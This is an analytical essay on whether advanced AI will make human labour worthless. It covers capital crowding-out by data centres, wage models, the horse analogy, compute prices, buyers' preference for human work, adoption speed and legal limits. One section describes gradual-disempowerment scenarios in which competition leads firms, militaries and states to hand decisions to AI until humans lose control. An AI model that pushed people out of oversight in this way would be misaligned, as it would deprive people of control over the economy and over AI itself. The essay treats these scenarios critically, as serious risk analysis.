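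AI may already be diverting some of the capital that workers would otherwise use. Krugman, in *Will AI Crowd Out Jobs?*, cites Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that a typical 200-megawatt data centre for training AI costs about $8.2 billion. It employs perhaps 50 to 150 people once it is running. The same money invested elsewhere would equip more than 10,000 workers, because the average American worker uses about $700,000 of capital. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the largest cloud companies to spend more than $10 trillion on data centres by 2032. By Krugman's rough calculation, that capital will employ about ten million fewer people than it would have in other industries.

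Krugman expects the result to be lower wages rather than ten million unemployed. For his estimate, he assumes that data centres displace other investment instead of attracting extra savings. The effect on wages could also be modest. In the formula above, removing a tenth of workers' capital lowers their wages by about 3 per cent, which leaves them far above subsistence.

### Could workers go back to the old economy?

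Restrepo reaches almost the opposite conclusion from Barnett. In his model, the arrival of AGI cannot reduce the total that workers earn.

Suppose the average worker produced and earned $150 a day before AGI, and the wage has since dropped to $100. A firm could hire a representative group of workers for $120 a day each, put them in a zone without AI and have them work as they did before AGI. It would make $30 a day on each of them. Other firms would copy it and compete for workers until the wage was back to $150.

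The group has to be representative, because a zone with only lawyers would have nobody to grow food. The result therefore holds for workers' total pay, but not for the pay of every occupation. Trammell similarly says in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* that in the most straightforward models, wages rise once machines can do everything people can.

Thompson and colleagues question whether moving from today's partly automated economy to a fully automated one would help workers who already use machines. They cite research showing that wages fall when machines take over mainly the most expert parts of a job.

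If the people on the adjusters' island can build as well as they can adjust, they would earn 0.5 with no machines. Their wage is 2 just before machines become able to adjust, then falls back to 0.5. Restrepo's result still holds, because he compares the final wage with what people earned before they had any compute.

The zone also needs land and energy. Suppose each worker uses land that originally rented for $15 a day, so she produces $165 and keeps $150. If the AI economy bids up land rents tenfold, the zone must pay $150 for the same land, and she keeps $15. If rents rise more than elevenfold, the zone can't pay her anything. This is why wages can fall by 37 per cent in Barnett's formula. Without land in the formula, labour and capital could both grow a hundredfold without changing wages.

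Restrepo acknowledges this limit but replies that AGI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land, so they may not remain scarce. Even if they did, he argues, people's total income from wages, land and other scarce resources, not counting compute, would still rise. He writes that "we own these other factors just as we own labor."

Barnett's formula supports the claim about total income. Suppose the economy initially produces 100 units, of which 60 go to workers and 10 to landowners. After labour and capital grow a hundredfold, human workers receive 38 and landowners 631, so the two groups together have almost ten times as much as before. But income from land is less widely shared than wages, because many people own no land. A tenant who owns none would earn 37 per cent less while her rent rose, and the increase in average income from land would not help her pay it. Whether she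 is poor depends on how ownership is distributed, which is part of the dependence premise.

### Why the horses disappeared

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses. Tractors first reduced and then eliminated the role of horses in farming, and he expected people's role as the most important factor in production to decline in the same way.

The decline of horses suggests that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living. Horses presumably kept a comparative advantage in something, since engines still can't graze or heal their own injuries. Yet according to *On Comparative Advantage & AGI*, there are 40 per cent fewer horses in the world than in 1890, and 90 per cent fewer in Europe.

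Smith attributes the replacement of horses to the cost of urban land for stables and of the human labour needed to look after the animals. Engines made better use of that land and labour, so the horses were in the same position as the carer in the expensive treatment room. The cost of feed was not the cause, since Smith notes that calories became cheaper over the period.

Tabarrok gives three reasons why people should do better.

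One argument is that engines replaced horses more completely than AI will replace people. Economists call two workers *perfect substitutes* if one can replace the other at the same rate in every task. On Tabarrok's account, an engine was about 100 times as good as a horse at everything horses did. An AI, however, might be worth 1,000 software engineers but only two economists. People can then specialise in the work where AI's advantage is smallest, and each person who does so frees more AI for the work it does best. Even workers with and without degrees are far from perfect substitutes, so it would be surprising if people and AIs were.

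In the care example, a machine is 100 times as good as a person at reports but only 12.5 times as good at care. If it were 100 times as good at both, the carer would earn 1 report an hour instead of 8. Imperfect substitution therefore multiplies her wage by eight, but she still can't buy food that costs 100 reports a day. Tabarrok accepts that this part of his argument is not enough to guarantee high wages. He adds that AI could make the things people produce so plentiful that their price falls by more than people's productivity rises.

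His next reason is that people, unlike horses, can use better tools. Food is much cheaper than it was two centuries ago, but farmers in rich countries still make a living because tractors let each of them grow far more. If AI invents new tools and makes capital more abundant, people may become productive enough to keep their wages up.

This distinguishes people from horses, but may not distinguish them from machines. If a tool makes both the carer and the machines ten times as productive, her position relative to them doesn't change. She gains only if the tool helps people more than machines, or if the same progress makes food cheaper. Tabarrok's history of rising wages has a similar weakness. In the past, each new worker took about twenty years to raise and needed food. The owner of an AI can run another copy as soon as there is hardware for it, and will do so whenever the copy earns more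 than it costs. Critics of Tabarrok add that if an AI better than any human expert could run on 10 watts, the roughly 100 watts that a human body uses would run ten of them.

The third reason is that people own the AIs and will decide how to spend the proceeds, whereas horses owned and bought nothing. This may well be the most important difference, but it protects people as owners and customers, so it keeps wages up only if the owners choose to spend enough on human work.

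Tabarrok doesn't claim to have proved that wages will stay high. Unusually, he worries most about machines that are only moderately good. Fairly expensive robots with roughly human intelligence could take many jobs without making society much richer or speeding up invention. People would face competition from the robots without the growth that he expects would raise their pay.

### What machine work costs now

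The price companies charge for AI has been falling, while the rent for the processors it runs on has been rising. Companies usually charge by the *token*, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Nvidia, which makes most of these processors, said in November 2026 that token prices had fallen by nearly 60 per cent since May, according to IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*. It also said that the rent for its B300 processor had risen by more than 60 per cent since the launch, and that some customers renewing contracts for older processors were paying twice the original price.

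Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives similar figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In the first nine months or so of 2026, rents rose by 160 per cent for Nvidia's H200 processor, 120 per cent for the B200 and 35 per cent for the older H100. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year, although hardware of that age would normally be close to worthless. (Nvidia sells processors and Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI, so both benefit if people believe demand is strong.)

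Tokens can get cheaper while processors get more expensive if each processor produces many more tokens. If token prices fell by 60 per cent and rents rose by 60 per cent, a processor would need to produce four times as many tokens to earn the same revenue per dollar of rent.

The rising rents support Smith's claim that compute stays valuable as it becomes more useful, but they don't show that wages are safe. A worker's wage can fall if machines get better at her job faster than they get better at everything else. Suppose the compute that replaces a bookkeeper for a day costs $90. Rents then rise by 60 per cent, while better software does the same work with a quarter of the compute. The cost falls to $36, and so does the most an employer will pay her. That is less than the $40 a day that an islander needs to live on. If software improved just as quickly in every other use, rents could rise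 fourfold and her pay would be unchanged.

Employers also care less about the price of a token than about the price of finished work, which is harder to establish. A newer model may use three times as many tokens on a job because it plans, checks and starts again, so even if each token is 60 per cent cheaper, the job costs 20 per cent more. If each attempt costs $10 and half of them succeed, each success costs $20, plus the cost of finding out which attempts failed. The budget for each project on the Remote Labor Index rose fivefold, but this doesn't show whether each successful project became cheaper or more expensive, because the budget may not have been fully spent and the newer model completed many more projects.

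Thompson and colleagues argued in October 2025 that many tasks would cost orders of magnitude more with AI than with people, and that this could delay automation for a long time. If the cost per task fell too slowly, firms might never find it worthwhile to buy enough compute, and the growth of compute could level off. There would then be no hundredfold increase in labour to push wages down.

One of Thompson and colleagues' examples is ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that test whether an AI can work out and apply rules it hasn't seen before. The best AI had scored 16 per cent, compared with 62 per cent for the average person, even though the cost per puzzle had risen more than a thousandfold. They inferred that matching people on such tasks might take many orders of magnitude more compute. In 2026, however, the best scores passed 90 per cent, so the puzzles were evidently not a lasting obstacle,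 although the scores alone don't show how much they cost to achieve.

They also cite a 2024 analysis of jobs that computer vision can already do, such as inspecting goods by eye. It found that people would remain cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. That can't apply to every such job, because a cost that halves every year falls about a millionfold in twenty years. Jobs that people keep for that long must be extraordinarily expensive to automate at first, perhaps because a small firm would have to pay for a whole system to replace a few minutes of somebody's day.

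Machines are still far too expensive to satisfy the cost premise for physical work in general. By Anthropic's figures, robots can rarely compete on cost with workers paid American wages, and it is much harder for them to cost less than a worker needs to survive.

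## Would buyers still pay for work done by people?

If a day of machine work costs $1 and a person needs $40 a day to live, no employer will save money by hiring her. She can still earn a living if customers will pay $40 for a day of her work because a person is doing it. The demand premise is that this won't happen often enough to keep people in general employed.

*What will remain for people to do* asks what paid work would be left if machines did every economically useful task more productively than people. The answer depends partly on why customers choose people now.

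### Reasons to hire a person

A mother might hire a human piano teacher for her son even though a machine gives lessons for much less. She may have noticed that the machine fails to detect when he tenses his wrist. She may believe that machines teach badly, when in fact their pupils play just as well. Or she may want her son to learn from someone who loves playing, and would pay for that even if the machine's pupils played better.

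A customer who chooses a human teacher only because she wants good teaching will switch once machines teach better. If she chooses a person because she is mistaken about the machine, she may switch once she learns the facts, though that could take years. Only an *intrinsic preference*, in which having a person do the work is part of what she is buying, can outlast machines that are better at everything.

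Professional chess survives because its audience prefers human players, and *AGI will not make labor worthless* uses it to argue that outperforming people at a narrowly defined job isn't enough to replace them. *A taxonomy of jobs deeply resistant to TAI automation* claims more broadly that some jobs will survive "transformative AI" (TAI) that outperforms people in all cognitive and physical labour. But it doesn't assume that this AI is also cheaper than people, so the surviving jobs may include some that last only because the AI is expensive, and those will disappear when it becomes cheap.

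It is often hard to tell whether customers value the human part of a service or something a machine could also provide. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Imas describes how Starbucks automated more of its coffee-making to raise its margins, then reversed course and hired more baristas per store. Its chief executive said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had persuaded more customers to stay. Imas concludes that customers value the human part of the service. But a machine can pour coffee into a ceramic cup, and some customers may have stayed for the seats. Of the three changes, only the handwritten notes are likely to be worth more because a person made them.

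Hiding who did the work also can't show whether buyers would still pay for work done by people. If listeners can't tell a machine's song from a person's, the person's song isn't noticeably better, but some listeners may still want it once they know which it is. A family that treasures a letter from a dead grandmother wouldn't trade it for a perfect forgery. A better test is to tell buyers truthfully that the machine's work is just as good, then ask what they would pay for each.

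### Athletes and therapists

Thompson and colleagues doubted that compute could replace athletes because spectators are interested in human struggle. That interest is an intrinsic preference. A robot that ran 100 metres in five seconds wouldn't make the Olympic final any less interesting.

Restrepo anticipates a similar objection, that the human touch of therapists and doctors may be impossible to copy. He answers that enough compute may make up for its absence. He asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if a machine worked as well as the best therapists, knew the client perfectly, never got tired and was available at any time. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better machine doctor because it lacked the human touch.

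In his model, this means that spending more on compute can make up for the lack of a human touch. Suppose the techniques of therapy take $5 of compute an hour, and eight times as much compute makes up for everything a client misses about a person. The machine then costs $40 an hour, and a human therapist can't charge more than that.

The argument is convincing for the sick child, because the parents want a cure. It is also plausible for a client who only wants to be less anxious. But a widower may want to talk to someone who has also lost a wife, and no amount of compute can turn a machine into such a person. For him, compute can't do all valuable work, which contradicts the first premise of Restrepo's model. (Restrepo puts the argument forward only tentatively, with the words "if valid".)

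Whether a preference is intrinsic also affects how much people can earn. Restrepo expects that people may keep doing live performance and entertainment, but only because automating them would take a lot of compute that has better uses elsewhere. As with other supplementary work, the cost of that compute would limit pay. If customers insist on a person, that limit doesn't apply. The widower might pay $400 an hour if he were rich enough, although at some price he would rather spend the money on something else.

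### What people pay in experiments

Imas reports two sets of experiments that bear on what buyers want, though he doesn't say how many people took part in either.

In experiments Kristof Madarasz helped run, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for the same product when they learned that others, chosen at random, couldn't have it. The buyers were anonymous, so they weren't trying to impress anybody, and because the exclusion was random, they couldn't infer quality from scarcity. They seem simply to have enjoyed having something that other people couldn't get.

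Imas and Graelin Mandel then had people bid for physical art prints described as involving AI to different degrees. People valued a human-made print 44 per cent more when it was the only copy than when it was one of many, but an AI-generated print only 21 per cent more. Imas attributes the difference to people seeing anything made by AI as reproducible, however few copies the seller claims to have made.

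These percentages measure how much value a print gains from being the only copy, not how much more people will pay for human art. If both kinds of print were worth $100 when there were many copies, the only copy of the human print would be worth $144 and the only copy of the AI print $121, a difference of 19 per cent. That difference would change if the two had started at different prices.

A 19 per cent premium would also not be enough to live on if machines were very cheap. If machine work were priced at $1 a day, a human worker would earn $1.19. To earn $40, she would need customers to pay 40 times the machine's price. They might do so if the premium is a roughly fixed sum, since a parent who would pay $20 extra for a human piano teacher today might still pay $20 extra when machine lessons cost almost nothing. If the premium is a percentage, it will shrink as machine work gets cheaper.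 An experiment to find out which is true would have to vary the machine's price over a wide range.

Another problem with relying on exclusivity is that people can enjoy it without employing anybody. A house on the only beach in town is exclusive, and so is a first edition by a dead author. Even an AI-generated print gained 21 per cent from being the only copy. If rich people mainly want what others can't have, much of their money may go to the owners of scarce things rather than to workers.

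Some reluctance to deal with machines may also wear off. In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) found that people changed their preference as they learned. In a related study, *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, they simulated societies of people and unusually cooperative AI agents in experiments with 675 participants, and found that misplaced trust led to worse choices of partner.

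These results are bad news for workers whose customers have simply misjudged the machines. But people choose a partner in such games largely for how well the partner will treat them, so the results don't show that people who want human company for its own sake will stop wanting it.

### A small share of a much larger economy

Suppose an economy produces 100 units and pays workers 60 of them. Machines then become able to do everything, output grows a hundredfold to 10,000 units, and buyers continue to spend 2 per cent of all income on work they want a person to do. Workers now receive 200 units. The labour share has fallen from 60 to 2 per cent, but total pay is about 3.3 times what it was.

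A Justified Posteriors podcast episode on Restrepo's chapter similarly concluded that real wages could rise while labour's share of income collapses, provided people still trade in tasks where customers prefer a person.

The result depends on growth as well as on the reserved share:

| Share of income spent on human work | Output × 10 | Output × 100 | Output × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.08 | 0.83 | 8.3 |
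| 2% | 0.33 | 3.3 | 33 |
| 10% | 1.7 | 17 | 167 |

The figures in the table are total pay as a multiple of its original level. If workers receive 2 per cent of output and output grows only tenfold, they lose two-thirds of their pay, so they could do badly if machines took over most jobs before the economy had grown much. With hundredfold growth, a share of 0.6 per cent is enough to keep total pay at its original level.

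Pay here is measured by how much general output it can buy, and machines now make nearly all of that output. A carer who earns 3.3 times as much can buy 3.3 times as many shoes and phones. But her piano teacher's hourly rate has also risen 3.3-fold, so an hour of the carer's pay still buys only an hour of the teacher's time. A retired man whose pension hasn't risen can buy the same amount of machine-made goods as before, but 70 per cent less of other people's work.

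The owners of machines have gained far more than the carer. Their income has risen 245-fold, from 40 units to 9,800, and they are bidding for the same limited number of human hours. If everybody spends 2 per cent of their income on human work, wage earners buy only 2 per cent of that work and owners buy the rest. When wage earners had 60 per cent of all income and bought the same mix of goods as everyone else, 60 per cent of human work went into the things they bought.

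Owners therefore also supply 196 of the 200 units that workers earn, and other workers supply only 4. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), the transcript of an interview with Imas and the economist Phil Trammell, gives the reason. People may pay one another for performances and coffee, but they also buy machine-made goods, so money keeps leaving the human part of the economy.

Workers can't do much about this by hiring each other. If they spent half their pay on human work while owners still spent 2 per cent, total pay would rise from 200 to about 385, which is still less than 4 per cent of output. If owners spent nothing on human work, pay would fall towards zero, because half of what workers earned would leak away each time they spent it. (They could avoid this by growing their own food and making their own clothes, but they would need land.)

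Owners may not spend all their income on consumption. If they put nine-tenths of it into building more machines without human labour, workers receive only 2 per cent of the remaining tenth. Their total pay is then about 20 units, a third of what it was, even though owners like human service as much as before.

### Will richer buyers want more human work?

So far the reserved share has been fixed, but Imas expects rich countries to spend a growing share on what he calls the relational sector. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he defined this as goods and services valued partly because a person was involved. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality as well as the arts.

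Like Baumol, Imas starts from the decline of farming, which employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent today. People could eat only so much, so as food got cheaper they spent more on manufactured goods and then on services. He cites an estimate by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri that rising incomes account for more than 75 per cent of such shifts, and changes in relative prices for about a quarter. He infers that people who can easily afford machine-made goods will turn to goods that machines can't supply, especially because the desire to have what others lack is never satisfied.

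He supports this with a 2022 survey of American households. The richest fifth spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, but the ratio was much larger for eating out, entertainment and education.

How much buyers would spend on human work depends on its *income elasticity*, the percentage by which spending on something rises when income rises by 1 per cent. If 2 of the economy's original 100 units are spent on work that people buy because a person does it, and output then grows a hundredfold, an elasticity of 1 gives the 200 units calculated above. At 1.5, spending on human work grows to 2,000 units, a fifth of the economy, and workers earn 33 times what they did originally. At 0.5, it grows to only 20 units, and workers earn a third of what they did originally.

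In a comment under Imas's essay, Trammell objected that we can't measure this elasticity by comparing rich and poor households at one time, because economic growth brings new things to buy as well as larger budgets. Rich people have spent more than poor people on human performers since the Dark Ages. We are now hundreds of times richer than people were then, but the share of our spending that goes to human performers is roughly zero. Trammell thinks this is mainly because inventors have given us so many other things to buy. For the same reason, he says, we couldn't predict how an American on $40,000 today, who has a television, spends his money by studying someone in medieval England with 40 times the average income, who might have paid for musicians at dinner.

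Imas attributed the decline of traditional crafts to tight budgets. Most households bought machine-made chairs because they could afford nothing else, and they might want handmade ones when they are richer. This is possible, but Trammell's comparison casts some doubt on it, because budgets have already grown enormously.

Imas and Trammell disagree less than they seem to. Imas claims only that labour's share of income will remain substantial, not that it will rise or even stay where it is. Trammell's objection makes a substantial share doubtful, but pay can still rise as long as labour's share shrinks more slowly than the economy grows.

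Imas also points out that nearly 50 million Americans already work in relational jobs. That number doesn't show how many of their customers intrinsically prefer people, because no machine can yet look after a toddler or a confused patient. Likewise, rich parents may spend more on education because human teachers are still better. Demand for Trammell's performers is closer to a pure case of intrinsic preference, but performers do only a small part of the relational work Imas has in mind. We will be able to get better evidence when machines can teach as well as people, by checking whether parents who know this still pay for human teachers.

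### Work for more than a few stars

An intrinsic preference is of little use to workers if buyers can't tell who did the work. When a human-written song sells for $100 and a machine can write one for $1, a dishonest songwriter can make $99 by putting his name on the machine's song. Customers who suspect this will pay less even for songs that people did write. Imas expects some people to find work certifying where things came from. Certifiers would have to decide how much human work is enough, since a songwriter might let a machine write a song and then change two words. Until robots look like people, this is less of a problem for waiters and live musicians, because customers can see them.

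The preference also has to create enough jobs. It seems strongest in sport and music, but 50,000 people can watch 22 footballers, and millions more can watch on television. Suppose 100 workers share the 200 units from the earlier example, and five stars take 90 per cent. The other 95 get about 0.21 units each, compared with the 0.6 everyone earned before. Their pay has fallen by 65 per cent, although average pay has more than tripled.

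One prediction in a discussion under *Will we ever run out of new jobs* is that some "singularity-proof jobs" will survive because customers prefer people, but that not everybody will be able to move into them. Imas replies to a similar worry, that most people aren't artists, by saying that a worker only has to make a product feel as though someone made it for someone. Childcare fits this reply well because one carer can look after only a few children, and physical affection can't be broadcast. But parents also care a great deal about safety and how much their children learn, so many might choose a machine if it were better at both. The case for human jobs depends on buyers having a strong intrinsic preference for people in work like this, which employs many people, and not just in sport.

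Andrew Mayne, an AI developer and consultant, has predicted in Reason magazine that an AI economy will have zero unemployment. Even if he is right, the demand premise could still hold, because it requires only that people earn very little for their work. Pleasant work could be especially badly paid. Thompson and colleagues suggest that as people's basic needs are met, they may want work for creative expression and learning. If thousands of people want to be musicians and will play for free, audiences have less reason to pay them.

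Finally, the people who want human service need the money to buy it and the time to use it. Imas thinks his account fits rich countries best, and he is more worried about poorer countries that make commodities for export. A factory worker in Bangladesh can't cut hair in London without moving there. Imas also accepts that time limits how much human service people can use. If 1 per cent of the population owned all the machines, each owner would have to employ the equivalent of 99 people full-time to give everybody else a job, compared with only one if half the population owned them.

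## Would machines be used wherever they could be?

A haulage firm might not use driverless lorries even if they cost less than lorries with drivers, had fewer accidents and suited every customer. The firm may keep its drivers for ten years because its depots, insurance and contracts are all set up for lorries with drivers, or because the law requires a licensed driver. Voters may also want haulage to remain a human job, and support a tax on driverless lorries so high that nobody buys them.

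A firm that takes ten years to change only delays its drivers' obsolescence. The law and the voters' choice protect the drivers only while they last. So someone who rejects the adoption premise permanently needs a law or a choice that lasts, not just evidence that adoption is slow.

### Forty years to rearrange a factory

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that AI will be adopted slowly in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI normal in the way that electricity and the internet are, so it could still transform the economy over decades while people stay in control of it.

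They divide the process into stages. *Invention* produces new methods, such as language models, and *innovation* turns the methods into products. *Adoption* is one person's or firm's decision to use a product. *Diffusion* is the product's wider spread, which may require firms, laws and habits to change. In his 2026 conference talk, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan called the last and slowest stage *adaptation*. He said it had hardly begun even in programming, where people took up AI early. He speculated that companies might eventually write their own software instead of buying it.

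Electricity shows why that stage takes so long. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. At first, owners replaced only the engine with electric power, and gained little. They gained much more once they sent power wherever they needed it and laid out the building as a production line, which also meant hiring and training people differently. According to the economic historian Paul David, the benefits didn't show up in productivity statistics until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station.

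Safety concerns also delay adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals, such as who will commit another crime. Most rely on statistical methods that are decades old. One reason for caution is that a tool can do worse in use than in testing. Epic, a medical software company, sold a tool for detecting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

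The comparison with electricity gets weaker as machines become more capable. A machine that can do every job can also plan a factory's new layout and rewrite the contracts, which an electric motor couldn't do. New firms also don't have an old layout to replace. Some delays would remain however capable the machines were. For example, trials of a new medical treatment can take 10 to 15 years and require thousands of patients.

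Forecasts of the speed of change differ enormously. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes an "alarmed" camp who expect demand for labour to collapse in large parts of the economy within a few years. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that people who expect slow change point out that growth stayed near 2 per cent a year through the arrival of electricity, radio and computers, while those who expect fast change point out that growth has sped up over thousands of years. The first group doubts predictions of fast change because past inventions were also expected to change everything. The second doubts that bottlenecks will keep growth anywhere near 2 per cent, because many of those proposed turned out, on inspection, not to do so. Cotra leans towards the second view and doesn't know why the two groups fail to converge.

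In a 2026 talk, Narayanan argues that no laboratory achievement by an AI company will suddenly put everybody out of work. He distinguishes AI that builds its own successor, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence, and argues that achieving one doesn't guarantee the others. For example, an AI that can build a better AI would still need acceptance from hospitals, insurers and courts.

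This is a good argument against a sudden end to human work, but Narayanan expects the barriers to fall over a couple of decades. That delay could let a 50-year-old lorry driver retire before the machines arrive, but her daughter, who is just starting work, would still be in mid-career. The original essay explicitly makes no prediction about what comes after those decades.

Narayanan's answer for the daughter is human control. He and Kapoor expect more and more jobs to consist of controlling AI, much as a crane operator directs a machine that does the lifting. He says it would be dystopian for AI to own companies and hire and fire people, even if it did what its designers intended, and that preventing this will take policy and politics. He therefore relies on law and choice in the long run, and on slow adoption only to allow time for them.

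### What has happened to jobs so far

The best-known evidence that AI is already taking people's jobs is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States, to follow employment by age group in occupations ranked by how much of the work AI could do. They also compared workers within the same firm, in case the exposed workers happened to work for struggling firms. Since late 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones, while older workers in the exposed occupations had seen no such fall. In their August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", the young workers' employment was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

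A relative fall of 19 per cent doesn't mean that 19 per cent of these people lost their jobs. If employment in the unexposed occupations grew from 100 to 125, employment in the exposed ones could grow from 100 to 101 and still be 19 per cent behind. The comparison within firms also can't rule out every other cause. Technology companies hired many young programmers during the pandemic and might have cut back anyway.

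*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found that AI had close to zero effect on pay and hours in Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Users said that AI saved them about 3 per cent of their time, but the data ruled out average effects on either pay or hours larger than about 1 per cent. The two studies can both be right, since a drop in the hiring of beginners would barely change an average over all workers, and AI has improved a great deal since 2024.

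The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, according to figures discussed in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. At that rate, the remaining firms would take 13 years to adopt AI. But a firm where one clerk uses a chatbot counts as much as a firm that has replaced its whole accounts department, so this share is a poor measure of how much work machines do. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay makes the same point about individuals. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

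Sceptics often cite radiologists and translators, but neither occupation is a clear test of adoption. The number of radiologists is growing, and Narayanan says that they use AI enthusiastically and that cheaper scans lead to more scans. But the growth could also be because radiologists do much more than read scans, as Jones says, or because the law requires a doctor.

The evidence on translators is unsettled. Narayanan said in 2026 that their employment had stayed roughly stable, but his 2025 essay with Kapoor named translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses. Both statements might be defensible if they rest on different measures. Many translators are freelancers, who can lose half their income without anyone recording a lost job.

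Layoffs that companies blame on AI aren't good evidence either. In every case that Narayanan's team examined, the company was under financial pressure and may have used AI as an excuse.

In all these cases, as with programmers and bank tellers, machines could do only part of the job. The figures can show how quickly firms adopt a tool that saves money, and who suffers first, but not what firms would do with machines that could do the whole job. The number of horses and mules on American farms kept rising until about the end of the First World War, three decades after Karl Benz built his first car, so a study of farm horses in 1910 would have found no sign of displacement.

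### How competition could remove people

According to the argument from competition, slow adoption of AI would only be temporary, and refusing to adopt it would be futile. Cotra has called the end point of this competition the "obsolescence regime", in which people who rely on human judgement in business, politics or war lose to those who let AI decide.

The process could start with routine purchases, such as steel. In a scenario from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a manufacturer automates its purchasing, then its scheduling and deliveries. It buys more from automated suppliers because they answer in seconds, while human suppliers take hours. A chief executive who insists on approving every major decision finds that her company takes hours to close deals, while her competitors take minutes. *TASRA* (2023) describes how this would spread, as fully automated companies prefer to trade with each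 other. A firm that keeps people involved in its decisions then loses business, even from partners that don't object to dealing with people.

The firm also hands over larger decisions over time. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes a company that at first gives an AI detailed descriptions of the advertisements it wants. After a successful year, the company finds it does better by telling the AI to produce another campaign based on what worked. Its staff no longer run its advertising, though nobody decided that they should stop. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) compares a company that refuses AI to a clothing company still using hand looms.

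Handing work over to AI could also bring a very large advantage. Cotra and Piper, in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, estimate that a laboratory with AI that could fully replace its staff could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold. Competitors that waited a year to see the results might never catch up.

AI Impacts records the objection that people already own software far better than they are at many things and have not generally lost power to it. A shopkeeper whose computer does her accounts still decides what to sell. But if the argument from competition is right, she will hand over that decision too once a machine can make it better than she can. The objection therefore helps only if she would keep some decisions for herself even when machines could make them better.

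Whether keeping people puts a firm at a competitive disadvantage depends on what they contribute. Suppose a bank uses a machine to approve loans, and it makes a mistake on one loan in 50. If each mistake costs $1,000, mistakes cost an average of $20 a loan. If a human checker costs $5 a loan and catches every mistake, a bank without checkers is $15 a loan worse off than rivals that have them, so competition gives banks a reason to keep checkers. If the machine improves to one mistake in 500 loans, mistakes cost only $2 a loan, and a bank that keeps its checkers is $3 a loan worse off than rivals without them.

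But if customers bear 90 per cent of the damage, the original machine's mistakes cost the bank only $2 a loan. The bank then saves money by dismissing the checkers, even though they prevent $20 of harm for $5. Competition can therefore lead firms to dismiss people who are still useful. If the law made the bank pay for the whole loss, the bank would keep the checkers until the machine improved.

### Who can afford to refuse?

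A firm without rivals can keep its staff and stay in business even if AI would be cheaper. A water company that refuses AI gives up some profit, but its customers can't leave. Its shareholders may still demand the savings, so a monopoly has a reason to use AI even though it could survive without it.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* takes this objection further. It questions why the few dozen people who control the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China would keep competing so hard if AI advisers truthfully told them that their rivalry would end badly for all of them. But knowing that a race is ruinous doesn't by itself end it, because each of them might lose more by stopping alone than by carrying on. A few dozen people can at least meet and make a deal, which thousands of hauliers can't.

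In a regulated profession, the law makes every firm bear the same cost. If every contract needs a lawyer's approval, a law firm can't undercut its rivals by dismissing all its lawyers, but it can still reduce what they do. Suppose a machine drafts 1,000 contracts a day and a lawyer takes half an hour to read one properly. The firm needs 63 lawyers working eight-hour days to read them all, but only one to sign them. Competition will push firms towards employing just one unless somebody checks that the contracts are read.

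Even a conscientious checker may come to trust the machine too much. According to Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, the main danger of military AI is that people rely on it too much. Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, which interviews the economist Christian Catalini, makes a similar point about business, where companies can delegate more and more work to AI but people can check only so much of it.

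Armies are under more competitive pressure than companies to use machines, because losing a war is worse than losing customers. A guest in an interview by Rodriguez explains that armies have squads, platoons and battalions because no commander could give orders to 10,000 soldiers individually. An AI might coordinate all of them at once and respond to the enemy's movements as they happen. A country could then safely keep human commanders for every unit only if its rivals did the same.

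States can agree to limit AI, as they have agreed to limit nuclear weapons. *Keep the Future Human* proposes an international agency whose limits on the computation used to train and run AI would be legally binding in the countries that sign. Kokotajlo's *AI 2040: Plan A*, which he discussed in a Lawfare podcast, proposes delaying superintelligence. An agreement to limit computation looks easier to enforce than a promise to keep people in command, because inspectors can count the chips in a data centre but can hardly tell whether a general thought about an AI's plan before approving it.

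The argument from competition is strongest for ordinary firms in an open market and for hostile states that can't inspect each other. It is much weaker where one authority can bind all the competitors and remains willing to do so as the machines improve.

### Laws that require a person

Some legal barriers already exist. In 2025 Illinois prohibited companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional, which protects therapists' jobs even when clients would be happy with a machine. Medical devices that use AI need approval from American regulators, and the European Union's AI Act imposes strict requirements on high-risk uses.

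California's 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone preserves part of the manager's job and might prevent some unfair dismissals, but it doesn't stop automation. A manager can still decide to dismiss 300 people and replace them with machines.

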